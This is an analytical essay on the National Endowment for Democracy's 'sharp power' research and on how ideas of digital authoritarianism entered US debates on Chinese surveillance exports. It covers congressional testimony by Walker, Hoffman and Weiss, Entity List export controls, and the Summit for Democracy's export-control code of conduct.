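# The National Endowment for Democracy and the idea of digital authoritarianism in US policy

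## What do "sharp power" and "digital authoritarianism" mean, and what is NED's part in them?

The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) is a private American foundation that gives grants to civic groups, independent media, trade unions and other democratic organisations abroad. Congress set it up in 1983 and supplies nearly all of its money. NED's research arm, the International Forum for Democratic Studies (the Forum), is best known for introducing the term "sharp power" in 2017 to describe how China and Russia use censorship and manipulation to exert influence inside democracies. The term "digital authoritarianism" spread through Washington at about the same time. It means the use of digital technology by authoritarian governments to surveil, repress and manipulate people, at home or abroad. Much of the American debate about it concerns the surveillance equipment that Chinese companies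 sell to other governments.

"Sharp power" and "digital authoritarianism" often appear together, but NED coined only the first. Deciding whether its work then shaped what Congress and the executive branch did about Chinese technology, or merely resembled it, requires evidence of who testified, who cited whom, and who took which job. Critics also ask whether the terms describe the facts or mainly express a rivalry between great powers.

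### A private foundation with public money

NED grew out of a 1982 speech to the British Parliament in which President Ronald Reagan promised to foster "the infrastructure of democracy": a free press, unions, political parties and universities. Congress passed the NED Act the following year with support from both parties. NPR (2025) summarised its purposes as supporting democracy, extending American soft power and countering Soviet influence.

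NED is legally a private nonprofit, not a government agency. Its president, Damon Wilson (2026), told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *The National Endowment for Democracy* that it was set up this way because democratic movements often cannot work safely or credibly through official channels. Financially, it is much less independent. The NED Act directs that NED "shall" receive an annual grant through the State Department, and NED's *Statement on NED's Funding Disruption and Program Suspensions* says that direct appropriations from Congress make up 95 percent of its funding. Wilson told the committee that NED "does not conduct foreign policy", and also that it "helps America compete with authoritarian rivals" and that programmes related to China are its largest investment. This matters when reading NED's research on China, because NED has a declared stake in the rivalry it describes.

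NED gives out most of its money as grants, which totalled about $271 million in fiscal year 2025 and supported more than 1,550 projects in over 90 countries. Some of the money goes through four "core institutes" tied to the two main parties, business and organised labour. Wilson put research and development at one percent of spending. If that figure includes the Forum, the ideas discussed here come from a very small part of the organisation.

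*International Forum for Democratic Studies*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, dates the Forum to April 1994 and lists the *Journal of Democracy* among the Forum's programmes. NED shares the journal's copyright with Johns Hopkins University Press. The journal published the fullest statement of the sharp power idea, Walker (2018), *What Is "Sharp Power"?*, when Christopher Walker was NED's vice-president for studies and analysis. The article is useful as an explanation of the idea, but it is not independent confirmation of the Forum's work.

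NED lost access to its federal funding on January 22, 2025, according to its complaint as recorded in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*. It suspended support for nearly 2,000 partners and furloughed most of its staff. In late February, NED announced that the Forum would suspend its activities from March 1 because NED could not access the funds Congress had appropriated. NED sued on March 5. Five days later the government released about $97 million, and NED began making grants again. On August 11, Judge Dabney Friedrich ordered the government to stop withholding NED's 2025 funds, concluding that NED was likely to win and that officials had withheld the funds for impermissible policy reasons. The ruling makes it hard to treat NED as an arm of whichever administration is in office.

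The Forum has only partly resumed its work. In the summer of 2025, Forum staff member Beth Kerley moderated an NED discussion of Chinese artificial intelligence and censorship, and a September event addressed "sharp power" tactics by name. NED's *About the Forum* describes the Forum in the present tense. But NED's listing of Forum work shows no new report since February 2025, and NED as a whole has cut its staff by 35 percent.

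The fight over NED's budget also continues. In January 2026 the House voted 291 to 127 against an amendment from Republican Representative Eli Crane to bar funds for NED. International Business Times UK counted 81 Republicans who sided with the Democrats. Crane had told The Daily Signal that NED "supported censorship programs" and "regime change politics". On February 3 Congress appropriated $315 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Spending Panel Defends International Aid Agency Targeted by GOP* (2026) reports that at a hearing three weeks later, Mario Diaz-Balart, the Republican who leads the House subcommittee responsible for NED's funding, acknowledged to colleagues that NED "has made mistakes in the past" but defended it as quick to correct them. In March NED went back to court, alleging that the government had failed to release about $105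 million of its 2026 money. It withdrew its request for a second injunction within weeks, and the case was still open at the end of October.

For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested no money for NED. In July the House passed a bill that included $296.1 million for it. A stopgap law keeps most programmes near their 2026 levels until December 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). In *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?* (2026), Owen Kirby doubts that the old consensus will hold. Kirby used to work at the International Republican Institute, one of NED's core institutes, which dismissed 85 percent of its staff in 2025.

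### Sharp power

Walker and his colleague Jessica Ludwig first used the term "sharp power" in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2017. The National Endowment for Democracy's report *Sharp Power* followed in December. China and Russia had spent billions of dollars on broadcasters, cultural institutes and exchange programmes, which analysts usually classed as soft power, but neither country had become better liked in the democracies. Walker and Ludwig thought the money had not been wasted and was buying something other than affection. They defined sharp power as power that "pierces, penetrates, or perforates" the political and information environment of the target country. Unlike soft power, which works through attraction, it works through distraction and manipulation, but it stops short of the open force or coercion of hard power.

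They say a "glaring asymmetry" makes this possible. Beijing and Moscow keep foreign political and cultural influence out at home while using the openness of democracies abroad. An American university can host a Chinese state institute, but China offers no reciprocal opening. Closure at home also gives Beijing and Moscow leverage, because they can grant or withhold access. Walker's 2018 article gives examples. In 2014 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation won a deal to reach Chinese audiences, and its managers agreed to drop news and current affairs that Beijing disliked from its Mandarin service, in Australia as well as overseas. In August 2017 Cambridge University Press removed about 300 journal articles from a Chinese website after a state agency threatened to block all of its journals in China. Both institutions later reversed course after criticism at home.

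The evidence in the 2017 report comes from three think tanks, all members of the Forum's own research network. They compiled inventories of what the Chinese and Russian governments, or their surrogates, were doing in four young democracies. A think tank in Bratislava covered Slovakia, one in Warsaw covered Poland, and one in Buenos Aires covered Argentina and Peru. The Forum chose Central Europe and Latin America because China and Russia had already invested heavily there. The inventories covered media, academia, culture, and think tanks and policy circles. The researchers gathered earlier studies, interviewed local journalists, academics and students, surveyed themes in the press and on social media, and reviewed events that cultural institutions and universities had organised.

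An inventory like this can show that the activity exists and roughly what form it takes, but not that anyone changed their mind or kept quiet as a result. A sample picked for heavy investment is also weak evidence of how common the pattern is elsewhere. And if poor opinion polls don't count as a sign that the effort has failed, it is unclear what would. Walker called sharp power "remarkably successful so far", but a few pages later in the same article he allowed that the results of these influence campaigns were still unclear. The censorship cases are stronger evidence than the inventories because they show the demand, the concession and what was censored.

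The think tanks did not study surveillance exports. The 2017 report discusses China's censorship of its own internet as a guide to how the party behaves abroad, but cameras, facial recognition and police command centres fall outside all four sectors it covers. It recommends building expertise on China and Russia, exposing disguised influence, strengthening democratic societies against it, reaffirming democratic values and rethinking the idea of soft power. None of these recommendations concerns trade in technology. The report's findings therefore do not support claims about Chinese surveillance equipment, even when those claims use its vocabulary.

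The Forum's work on such threats began before Congress called for it, though Congress may have enlarged it. The Forum's 2025 suspension notice traces the work to 2017, when Congress directed NED to tackle "emerging challenges to democracy", but the researchers on the sharp power project had already met in Washington in May 2016.

Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who had introduced the term "soft power" in 1990, answered within weeks. In a Project Syndicate column that Asia Times (2018) also carried, Nye (2018) warned democracies not to overreact to Chinese information warfare and objected to the new category. He distinguishes hard from soft power by whether the other party has a real choice. A robber who takes your wallet at gunpoint uses hard power, whatever you think. Someone who persuades you to hand over the money uses soft power, because they have changed what you want. Threats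 and serious deception take the choice away even without violence, so he concluded that sharp power "is a type of hard power". In a later essay, *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, Nye called it "a new term that describes an old threat".

The disagreement matters in practice because Nye's test sorts cases differently. He held that democracies should accept the Chinese news agency Xinhua's open broadcasts abroad but expose China Radio International's covert backing of 33 stations in 14 countries. The Forum's report urged greater scepticism even towards exchange programmes with authoritarian backing. Nye thought well-run exchanges were legitimate and often useful to both sides, and he feared that by shutting down such activities, democracies would damage their own openness, which is a large part of their appeal.

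Walker replied for NED in February 2018, in a column that the Taipei Times (2018) reprinted. He wrote that "information warfare" was too narrow a description because it left out much of what China did in Latin America and Russia did in Central Europe. In his July article, he added that sharp power is not the opposite of soft power, that a state can use both, and that relying on the idea of soft power had made analysts complacent.

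Walker seems right that "information warfare" poorly describes a publisher withdrawing articles to keep its access to a market. But that case fits Nye's account of hard power rather well, since the publisher is responding to a commercial threat. The term "sharp power" is mostly useful for drawing attention to coercion and deception in universities, newsrooms and publishing houses, where people had been looking for attempts to win goodwill.

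### Digital authoritarianism and the Forum's turn to technology

"Digital authoritarianism" reached Washington by another route. Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, used the phrase in the title of its 2018 internet survey, *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*. In August 2019 Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole published *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism* at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They defined the term as authoritarian regimes' use of digital information technology to surveil, repress and manipulate populations at home and abroad.

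Digital authoritarianism only partly overlaps with sharp power. A police force that uses digital tools to track dissidents in its own capital practises digital authoritarianism, though it projects no influence into a democracy. A state-run language institute that discourages talk of Tibet on a foreign campus exercises sharp power without using digital technology. The Brookings definition depends on who is using the technology, so the same camera network counts as digital authoritarianism under an authoritarian government but not under a democratic one.

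The Forum connected the two ideas in April 2021, when NED published Samantha Hoffman's *Double-Edged Sword: China's Sharp Power Exploitation of Emerging Technologies*. The subtitle extended the 2017 term "sharp power" from media and culture to technology. Hoffman called the Chinese system "tech-enhanced authoritarianism" and developed the idea the following year in the *Journal of Democracy*. The Freedom House and Brookings reports had come out earlier, so the Forum was joining a discussion about technology that others had begun.

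Its most developed contribution came in February 2025, about two weeks before the suspension notice. Valentin Weber (2025), in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, shifted attention from particular devices to the data they yield. The East German secret police could record conversations, but an officer still had to listen to the tapes. Automated systems can now sort whole populations and flag trends with far less labour. Weber chose four technologies because each of them produces new data, opens up existing data or helps to combine it:

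- surveillance with artificial intelligence, including "city brains" that merge many streams of urban data and could help police stop protests before they start;
- neurotechnology, such as brain-computer interfaces, together with virtual reality, from which a company or a state might infer a person's mental state;
- quantum technology, above all computers that could one day break present-day encryption;
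- digital currency issued by a central bank, which could let the state watch purchases and control them.

Of the four technologies, city brains are already in use in China, while quantum code-breaking is still in the future. Weber thought China's digital currency would become more widely used only if Beijing could give people practical reasons to use it. The report is therefore largely a forecast, as the "could" in its subtitle, *How China's Development of Frontier Technologies Could Globalize Repression*, indicates. Weber also accepted that all four technologies carry risks of abuse wherever companies develop them. He focused on China because it lacks meaningful checks on power, and he argued against sceptics that Chinese methods spread to other countries.

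Weber made seven recommendations to democratic governments and civil society. They should track the spread of Chinese systems on a shared, regularly updated platform, and write rules for data from neurotechnology and virtual reality, including a ban on real-time police access in democracies. They should keep artificial intelligence systems transparent and open to challenge, and support technologies that protect privacy, so that buyers have an alternative to Chinese products. He wanted governments to slow China's progress towards code-breaking quantum computers while refusing to build backdoors into their own encryption. Civil society groups should move early to encryption that can withstand such computers, because states are already storing intercepted messages to decrypt later. Democracies should also be more active in the bodies that set international technical standards.

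Only the quantum recommendation involves restricting trade. Weber pointed to export controls on certain quantum computers that several members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, had already imposed. Those controls limit what China can buy but do little about what Chinese firms sell to third countries. Weber thought it "very difficult if not impossible" to stop non-military technology from crossing borders. He based this on facial-recognition cameras and "safe cities", the packages of cameras, recognition software and command centres that Huawei and others sell to city governments and police. He added that Chinese suppliers give autocratic buyers a way around the limited human rights controls that bind vendors in democracies.

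## How did these ideas enter the debate in Congress on Chinese surveillance exports?

On May 16, 2019, Samantha Hoffman and NED's Christopher Walker testified on the same panel at an open House Intelligence Committee hearing on "China's Digital Authoritarianism". This was nearly two years before NED published Hoffman's report on Chinese technology. Hoffman spoke as a fellow of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. The other witnesses were Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, and Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation.

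The committee had already held a hearing in February on the rise of authoritarianism around the world. Democracy Digest's *Authoritarian resurgence is a national security threat, Congress told* names four witnesses: former Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, former NATO chief Anders Rasmussen, the Chinese activist Teng Biao and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Kendall-Taylor had helped the CIA study what keeps authoritarian regimes in power, according to testimony that CNAS published as *Autocracy's Advance and Democracy's Decline* (2019). None of the four spoke for NED, though Albright chaired the National Democratic Institute, one of NED's core institutes.

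According to the transcript of the House Intelligence Committee's May 2019 hearing, *China's Digital Authoritarianism*, the Democratic chairman, Adam Schiff, introduced Walker as a witness invited on the Republican minority's recommendation. This is some evidence of NED's standing with Republican members. For the facts about surveillance exports, however, Schiff relied on Hoffman.

### Schiff's 46 countries

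Citing a report by Hoffman, Schiff told the hearing that Huawei had installed its "safe cities" in at least 46 countries. The prepared text of his remarks gives the same number (House Intelligence Committee, 2019). Schiff concluded that China was giving other governments the tools to "emulate Beijing's model of social and political control".

When Representative Joaquin Castro repeated Schiff's figure the same morning, Hoffman replied that ASPI had so far tracked 46 smart cities, most of them Huawei's. She had mentioned 47 examples earlier in the hearing, and her written statement, *China's Tech-Enhanced Authoritarianism* (2019), counted 75 "Smart City-Public Security" projects. By November ASPI's map showed 115 such projects, according to a summary by JD Supra, and 295 "surveillance relationships" in 96 countries. These totals count different things and none of them confirms Schiff's figure,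 but they leave little doubt that Chinese firms were selling such systems widely.

A count of projects cannot show what governments did with the equipment. Castro asked Hoffman whether ASPI had studied how governments behaved after adopting the equipment, and she had no findings on this. She mentioned a rough calculation that smart-city or 5G deals were about 3.5 times more likely where China had also provided loans or other assistance, but told the House Intelligence Committee that it was "not scientific".

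Hoffman worried less about imitation than about what the Chinese Communist Party could do with systems Chinese companies had built abroad. Chinese law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work and keep that assistance secret. Hoffman gave the example of Turkey, where at least 10,000 Uyghurs live in exile and where the mobile operator Turkcell had agreed in 2018 to work with Huawei on 5G and smart cities. She asked how far such a deal would extend the party's reach over those exiles, but did not claim to know the answer.

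She was already using the phrase "tech-enhanced authoritarianism", which later appeared in her report for NED. Her argument about surveillance technology therefore began at ASPI and reached a congressional committee before NED's Forum published it.

### What Walker said about technology and Ecuador

Walker's written statement, *China's Foreign Influence and Sharp Power Strategy* (2019), presented the Forum's idea of sharp power. He defined sharp power by its use of censorship and manipulation and credited the term to the Forum's 2017 report. Most of his examples came from publishing, the media, universities and film. Springer Nature, a large academic publisher, had blocked hundreds of articles on its Chinese website under pressure from Beijing. Chinese state media in Africa employed local editors, but editors in Beijing vetted their decisions on sensitive stories.

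He wrote that a full treatment of technology was "beyond the scope of this statement". His paragraphs on the subject deal mainly with online censorship: China's system for blocking foreign websites, its pressure on Google and Facebook to remove content, and the growing use of machine learning to combine censorship with surveillance. The phrase "digital authoritarianism" does not appear in the statement. Speaking to the committee, he added that Beijing's conduct in Xinjiang "cannot be delinked from its external diffusion of technology", then moved on for lack of time.

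Walker discussed an actual surveillance system under a different heading, "Corrosive Capital", which covered investment that exploits weak institutions. President Rafael Correa's government in Ecuador had negotiated a Chinese-financed loan to buy the equipment for ECU-911, a national monitoring system. Walker wrote that there was no meaningful public debate about the deal, and that civil society could examine the consequences only once the system was in place. He set the case beside a Chinese space station in Argentina and the decisions of Panama and El Salvador to drop diplomatic recognition of Taiwan. All these cases involved secrecy, and Walker's complaint would also have applied to a port or a power station bought in the same way.

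His recommendations also stayed close to those of the 2017 report, except that he replaced the call to rethink soft power with advice to learn from countries such as Australia. He proposed no restrictions on trade in technology. He described NED's response as helping think tanks, journalists and civic groups study Chinese influence and react to it. This response follows from his diagnosis, but it is also the work that NED funds.

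Walker came closest to the subject of the hearing when Representative Val Demings asked which countries might find China's model attractive. He said that sellers in Africa and Latin America presented the surveillance systems purely as public safety tools, but that some buyers had other ambitions. He added that the technology could "tip the balance in the wrong direction" in a country wavering between more and less democracy. This is plausible, but he named no country where it had happened.

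### Whether Beijing's intentions matter

Weiss accepted much of what the other witnesses described. In her written statement, *Testimony by Jessica Chen Weiss, Cornell University* (2019), she agreed that Chinese investment had made it cheaper for authoritarian and would-be authoritarian governments to monitor their citizens, that China's growth had shown that development does not require democracy, and that its vetoes at the United Nations had shielded other autocracies. She also wrote that Beijing's coercion of Chinese communities abroad and its campaign to shape foreign media went "well beyond soft power", which is close to the Forum's point.

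Unlike Schiff, Weiss thought digital authoritarianism could spread without Beijing trying to make other governments resemble its own. In her account, the Chinese Communist Party wants to secure its own rule and make the world safe for it, and cares little how other countries are governed. A camera network's effects therefore depend heavily on local politics, including whether laws restrict surveillance and whether voters can remove the people who run the network.

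She did not think Beijing was bent on destroying democracy, which might have justified containment. She argued that trying to counter Chinese influence everywhere would therefore harm American growth and free speech, and could turn China into the enemy that Washington feared. Her review of five surveys found Chinese opinion generally hawkish, so public talk of a "civilizational" threat was likely to increase the pressure on Beijing to act tough. She considered the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang far more urgent than technology exports.

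Schiff asked her why China was exporting the systems, if not to spread its model, and whether the motive should matter to American policy. According to the committee's transcript, she replied that "the primary driver on the Chinese side is economic at this point". She acknowledged concerns about strategic vulnerability and about how China might use the data. But she also wanted the committee to consider why governments wanted the technology and what they would have bought if China had not been the best supplier.

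Walker answered that China's intentions and the effects of its deals were related but distinct questions, and that arguing over whether China was trying to export its model could be unhelpful. He said it might be trying, and might try harder in time. Meanwhile, societies in Ecuador, Argentina, Zambia and elsewhere had entered into deals without the journalists or policy experts to understand them. He argued that dealings that kept terms opaque and constrained debate harmed democracy whatever Beijing intended, and that there was "enough happening at the moment that is corrosive in and of itself".

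This reply did not rebut Weiss's claim about motives, but it was reasonable, since a secret contract can do damage even if the seller only wants the money. Responsibility is harder to assign. Walker blamed Beijing's preference for dealing only with the top of the executive branch in written testimony, but Ecuador's own government also chose to avoid a debate. Showing that Chinese deals are especially corrosive would require comparing them with surveillance contracts won by firms from other countries. Neither witness had such a comparison, though Weiss asked for one when she wondered aloud who else might be selling the technology.

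Others on the panel and the committee challenged Weiss's account of China's motives. Representative Sean Patrick Maloney doubted that a concern for domestic control could explain Chinese activity from the Bahamas to the Arctic. Weiss answered that China's aims extended outwards from the party's survival to Taiwan and then to votes at the United Nations. Mattis disagreed with her. He saw the party as the means of making China a great power, and thought the emphasis on domestic security had led analysts to overlook its ambitions.

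Weiss cited Ecuador as evidence that a democracy could correct itself, because the government that took office in 2017 had promised to reverse some of its predecessor's autocratic policies, begun investigating abuses of the surveillance system and opened its records to *The New York Times*. Walker cited it as a case of a public finding out too late, which can also be true. When Representative Denny Heck asked what had led Ecuador to reconsider, Weiss said she did not yet know the case well enough to answer.

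She returned to it the following February in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* (2020), an essay for the website War on the Rocks, in a series that grew out of a workshop co-hosted by CNAS. She gave three reasons why the practices spread. First, governments imitate what seems to work, as Tanzania did when it passed cybersecurity laws that mirrored China's. Second, suppliers, including firms from democracies, make the tools easy to obtain. Third, powerful states, including the United States, weaken international norms when they tolerate intrusions on privacy.

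Weiss's most useful contribution was a standard of proof for claims about how the technology affects a country's politics. It requires asking how the countries that adopted the technology already differed from those that considered it and declined, and what the adopters would have done without it, since a government that lacks cameras may fall back on informers and beatings. She had made a similar point at the hearing, after Mattis described two brothers from South Sudan. The one educated in the United States wanted a free press and was now a political prisoner, while the one educated in China had joined the government and wanted stronger police. Weiss asked whether each had chosen his country of study because of views he already held.

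By that standard, Weiss's own example of Ecuador is weak. She offered it as a case of rollback and suggested studying such countries the way arms-control experts study states that gave up nuclear weapons. But she described only an election, an investigation and access for reporters, and gave no evidence that Ecuador had dismantled the system or passed a law to limit it.

The International Republican Institute (IRI), another of NED's core institutes, later also studied Ecuador, along with Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia. Its report *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (2024) covers Chinese police training and technology companies in each country. According to its summary, foreign adoption of the technology is "helping Beijing realize important policy goals", including making China's form of social control seem normal. The report emphasises Beijing's aims, which Walker had been willing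 to leave open.

### *The New Big Brother* and later testimony

Fourteen months after the hearing, Democratic staff on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee produced a much longer treatment of the subject, *The New Big Brother* (2020). Robert Menendez, the committee's senior Democrat, had commissioned it while his party was in the minority. *The New Big Brother* credited its definition of digital authoritarianism to the 2019 Brookings report, but left out the condition that the user be an authoritarian regime. Read literally, the new definition would also cover a democracy's police, though the staff evidently did not intend this. They noted that South Korea and Taiwan had used similar tools against Covid-19, and argued that the rule of law and accountable government separate such uses from repression.

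The executive summary and the chapter on China's domestic system cite sources including Freedom House, Human Rights Watch, ASPI and a great deal of journalism, but not NED or the Forum. The preface does use "sharp power", without credit, in a passage about technologies that shape "culture, education, and the media". The Forum coined the term and had focused on the same sectors in 2017, so the phrase comes from its work, directly or indirectly. But the mention is brief, and the argument about surveillance does not depend on it. Weiss also used the term in her 2020 essay while rejecting the idea of a Chinese campaign to export autocracy, so by then people could use it without sharing NED's view of China.

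The Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff made Ecuador one of their case studies after Walker had raised it in the House, but this is weak evidence of NED's influence because Weiss and the Senate staff could have found the case without NED. *The New York Times* had published its investigation of Chinese surveillance exports on April 24, 2019, three weeks before Walker testified. Weiss drew on the newspaper's reporting, and the Senate staff cited the investigation.

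Menendez agreed with Schiff rather than Weiss, writing that China was exporting products and training in an attempt to sway other nations towards its model. His staff were somewhat more careful. They distinguished ordinary commercial competition from activity that erodes democratic values, and acknowledged that China might, at best, be selling powerful surveillance tools without considering the consequences.

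The executive summary sets out four main proposals:

- a consortium of government and business to create an American alternative to Chinese 5G technology;
- a Digital Rights Promotion Fund for organisations resisting China's use of mass surveillance;
- a military service academy for cyber operations;
- a coalition of countries, led by the president, to counter digital authoritarianism.

The proposed fund resembles the kind of grant-making that NED does and that Walker had described to the House, but the summary does not attribute the idea to him or to NED. Export controls are not among the four proposals.

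Other organisations used the phrase "digital authoritarianism" before Congress without visibly drawing on NED's work. *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism*, testimony by a witness from the think tank CNAS, called on democracies to develop an alternative vision that would protect privacy. A Senate subcommittee discussed the threat again in September 2024. The witnesses listed in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Hearing on Threats to Cyberspace from Authoritarianism and Global Competition* came from the National Security Institute, the University of California, Irvine, and the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools against censorship.

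NED stayed in the debate mainly through Walker. After an appearance in May 2019, he testified to the Senate in June 2019 and May 2023, to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in November 2023, and to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in February 2025. These five appearances in under six years are good evidence that lawmakers and their advisers wanted to hear from NED about China, but weaker evidence that it influenced policy on surveillance exports. Those exports were on the agenda in May 2019, and Walker talked mostly about another subject.

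## What did export controls and the Summit for Democracy take from these ideas?

Walker proposed no trade restrictions when he testified in May 2019. Five months later the Commerce Department added eight Chinese technology companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive listed US goods and technology without a licence. The eight included Hikvision and Dahua, two of the world's leading makers of surveillance cameras. The decision limited what the companies could buy but did not bar the camera sales to other countries that had worried the House committee.

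### How a listing works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security then carries out the decision by issuing a rule, which the law exempts from the usual public comment.

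The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covered 28 organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, and the other eight were companies. According to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*, the companies included the two camera makers, the artificial intelligence firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the voice recognition company iFlytek.

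An American chip maker that wants to supply Hikvision must now apply for a licence for any item subject to US export rules, however ordinary. The exceptions that allowed some sales without a licence no longer apply. Officials presume they will refuse an application, except in a few categories they consider case by case, such as consumer goods that protect against chemical or biological agents.

Suppliers outside the United States may also need a licence, because the rules cover some foreign goods made with American technology. In June 2026 the Bureau fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that its German subsidiaries made and that Bosch knew were going to Huawei. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, reports the case.

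The 2019 rule applies when a listed company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. If Hikvision sells cameras to a police force in Africa, it is the seller, so its listing alone does not trigger a licence requirement. The listing can affect that sale only indirectly, by making Hikvision's components harder to get or more expensive. Seven years after the rule, *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) still described the company as the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment. The listing may have slowed Hikvision's growth, but it has not driven the company out of the market.

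The reason the Bureau gave for listing the companies was their part in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" in Xinjiang, not their exports. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations". The listings therefore dealt with the problem that Weiss had told the House committee was more urgent than exports, and they did not depend on whether Beijing was trying to spread its model abroad.

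### Human rights as a ground for listing

In a rule that took effect on March 28, 2023, the Bureau amended the listing criteria to specify that American foreign policy interests include "the protection of human rights throughout the world". The rule also added 11 organisations to the list: five electronics companies in Xinjiang, the Nicaraguan National Police, and five Russian and Burmese companies that dealt in or serviced military equipment for Burma's regime.

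The Federal Register's *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) presents the amendment as confirming a "longstanding position", and the Bureau's earlier actions support this. It had listed the Xinjiang companies in 2019 without the new wording, and its rules from 2012 and 2014 had already mentioned human rights abuses among the grounds for inclusion. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel, holding that listing human rights violators "falls comfortably within" Commerce's powers.

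The practice also predates both the Entity List cases and the Forum. In *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Administration* (2023), Thea Rozman Kendler of the Commerce Department recalled that in 1985 the United States restricted exports of certain computers to South African government agencies because such computers were used in repression under apartheid.

Rozman Kendler counted more than 100 listings on human rights grounds by September 2023, over 80 of them in China. Commerce also listed Chinese organisations for other reasons. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 37 Entities to Entity List* (2023) describes a round on March 2, 2023 that included 18 Chinese organisations that Commerce accused of supporting China's military modernisation and supplying, or trying to supply, a sanctioned Iranian entity. Only six of the additions, in China and Burma, concerned human rights.

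### The Summit's code of conduct

Through the Summit for Democracy, the Biden administration tried, among other things, to bring other governments into this kind of work. The United States convened the first two meetings, in December 2021 and March 2023, and South Korea hosted the third in Seoul in March 2024 (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024).

At the first Summit, on December 10, 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative. Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported it. The White House said the initiative would "help stem the tide of authoritarian government misuse of technology". That goal is very close to the idea of digital authoritarianism, although the announcement does not use the phrase.

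The announcement cited earlier American action over Xinjiang, the coup in Burma and commercial spyware. In November 2021, in a move unrelated to Chinese technology, Commerce had listed two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, for supplying spyware that foreign governments used against officials, journalists and activists.

The initiative's main product was a code of conduct, released at the second Summit on March 30, 2023. In the text that Australia's foreign ministry published, DFAT's *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, governments undertake to:

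- keep their laws and enforcement up to date, so that they can control exports of dual-use goods to customers likely to use them for serious human rights abuses;
- consult companies, researchers and civil society;
- share information about risks and good licensing practice;
- seek assurances from recipients that they will not misuse the goods or pass them on to abusers;
- encourage companies to check for human rights risks;
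- help other states to adopt similar controls.

The code is voluntary. It contains no penalties and no shared list of customers to refuse, and each government still makes its own licensing decisions. It also names no countries. The launch announcement focused on authoritarian governments, but the code covers misuse by "state and non-state actors" and allows for legitimate police uses of surveillance tools.

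Accounts differ on how many governments signed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) names 23 besides the United States, making 24 at the launch. A later list in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Linked with Human Rights Concerns in New Initiative* adds Costa Rica, bringing the total to 25, the figure the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gave in March 2024.

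China is not among the 25 governments that endorsed the code, so the code does not restrain the Chinese sales that dominated the debate in Congress. Ecuador did endorse it, but the code covers only what governments let their companies export, and Ecuador bought ECU-911.

Principles on governments' own use of surveillance technology accompanied the code. They matter because an export licence cannot restrain a government that buys from domestic suppliers, and because licensing officials need a standard for how a foreign police force may properly use a tool. SIPRI (2024) recommended that the code's subscribers draft common licensing guidelines and align them with work on domestic use by bodies such as the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments that promotes human rights online.

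In its assessment, SIPRI concentrated on cyber-surveillance tools such as spyware. It counted 49 states that had committed to controlling exports of these tools through the code, the Wassenaar Arrangement or the European Union. Most states had made no such commitment, and producers had shown that they could move between jurisdictions. EU members refused 67 licence applications in 2020 and 2021, but some reportedly approved sales to countries likely to abuse the tools. Governments also differed in which tools they controlled and how much they published. Prosecutions were rare, partly because software is harder to trace than physical goods.

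SIPRI nevertheless called export controls the most effective and actively used response to the spread of these tools. More signatories or better guidelines could address many of its criticisms, which concern coverage and enforcement, but Chinese camera exports would still not be subject to such controls unless China joined the code or adopted similar ones.

### NED's part

The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) contributed a paper on technology, *Emerging Global Challenges to Democracy*, to the 2023 Summit. Its account of the problem opens with "Digital authoritarianism is challenging democracy." It accuses China of "digital totalitarianism" at home and of exporting digital tools to every continent. Citing the Forum's own research, it says surveillance tools that use artificial intelligence have spread to at least 97 countries. It also argues that the popularity of Huawei's safe cities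 lets Beijing influence how governments use such technology in practice, whatever international standards bodies decide.

The paper's recommendations are mainly for civil society. Civic groups should work with journalists to expose abuses and secret contracts, help write rules on data and artificial intelligence, and learn to use the new tools themselves. As in Walker's 2019 testimony, the recommended work is the kind that NED funds.

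NED's Summit paper does not recommend export controls, though it summarises a 2022 Forum report that considered norms for the "design, export, and application" of surveillance systems. The initiative had begun more than a year before NED wrote the paper, and the paper's main proposals would have worked through different people. The clearest overlap is the code's promise to consult civil society, but that idea is too general to trace to NED.

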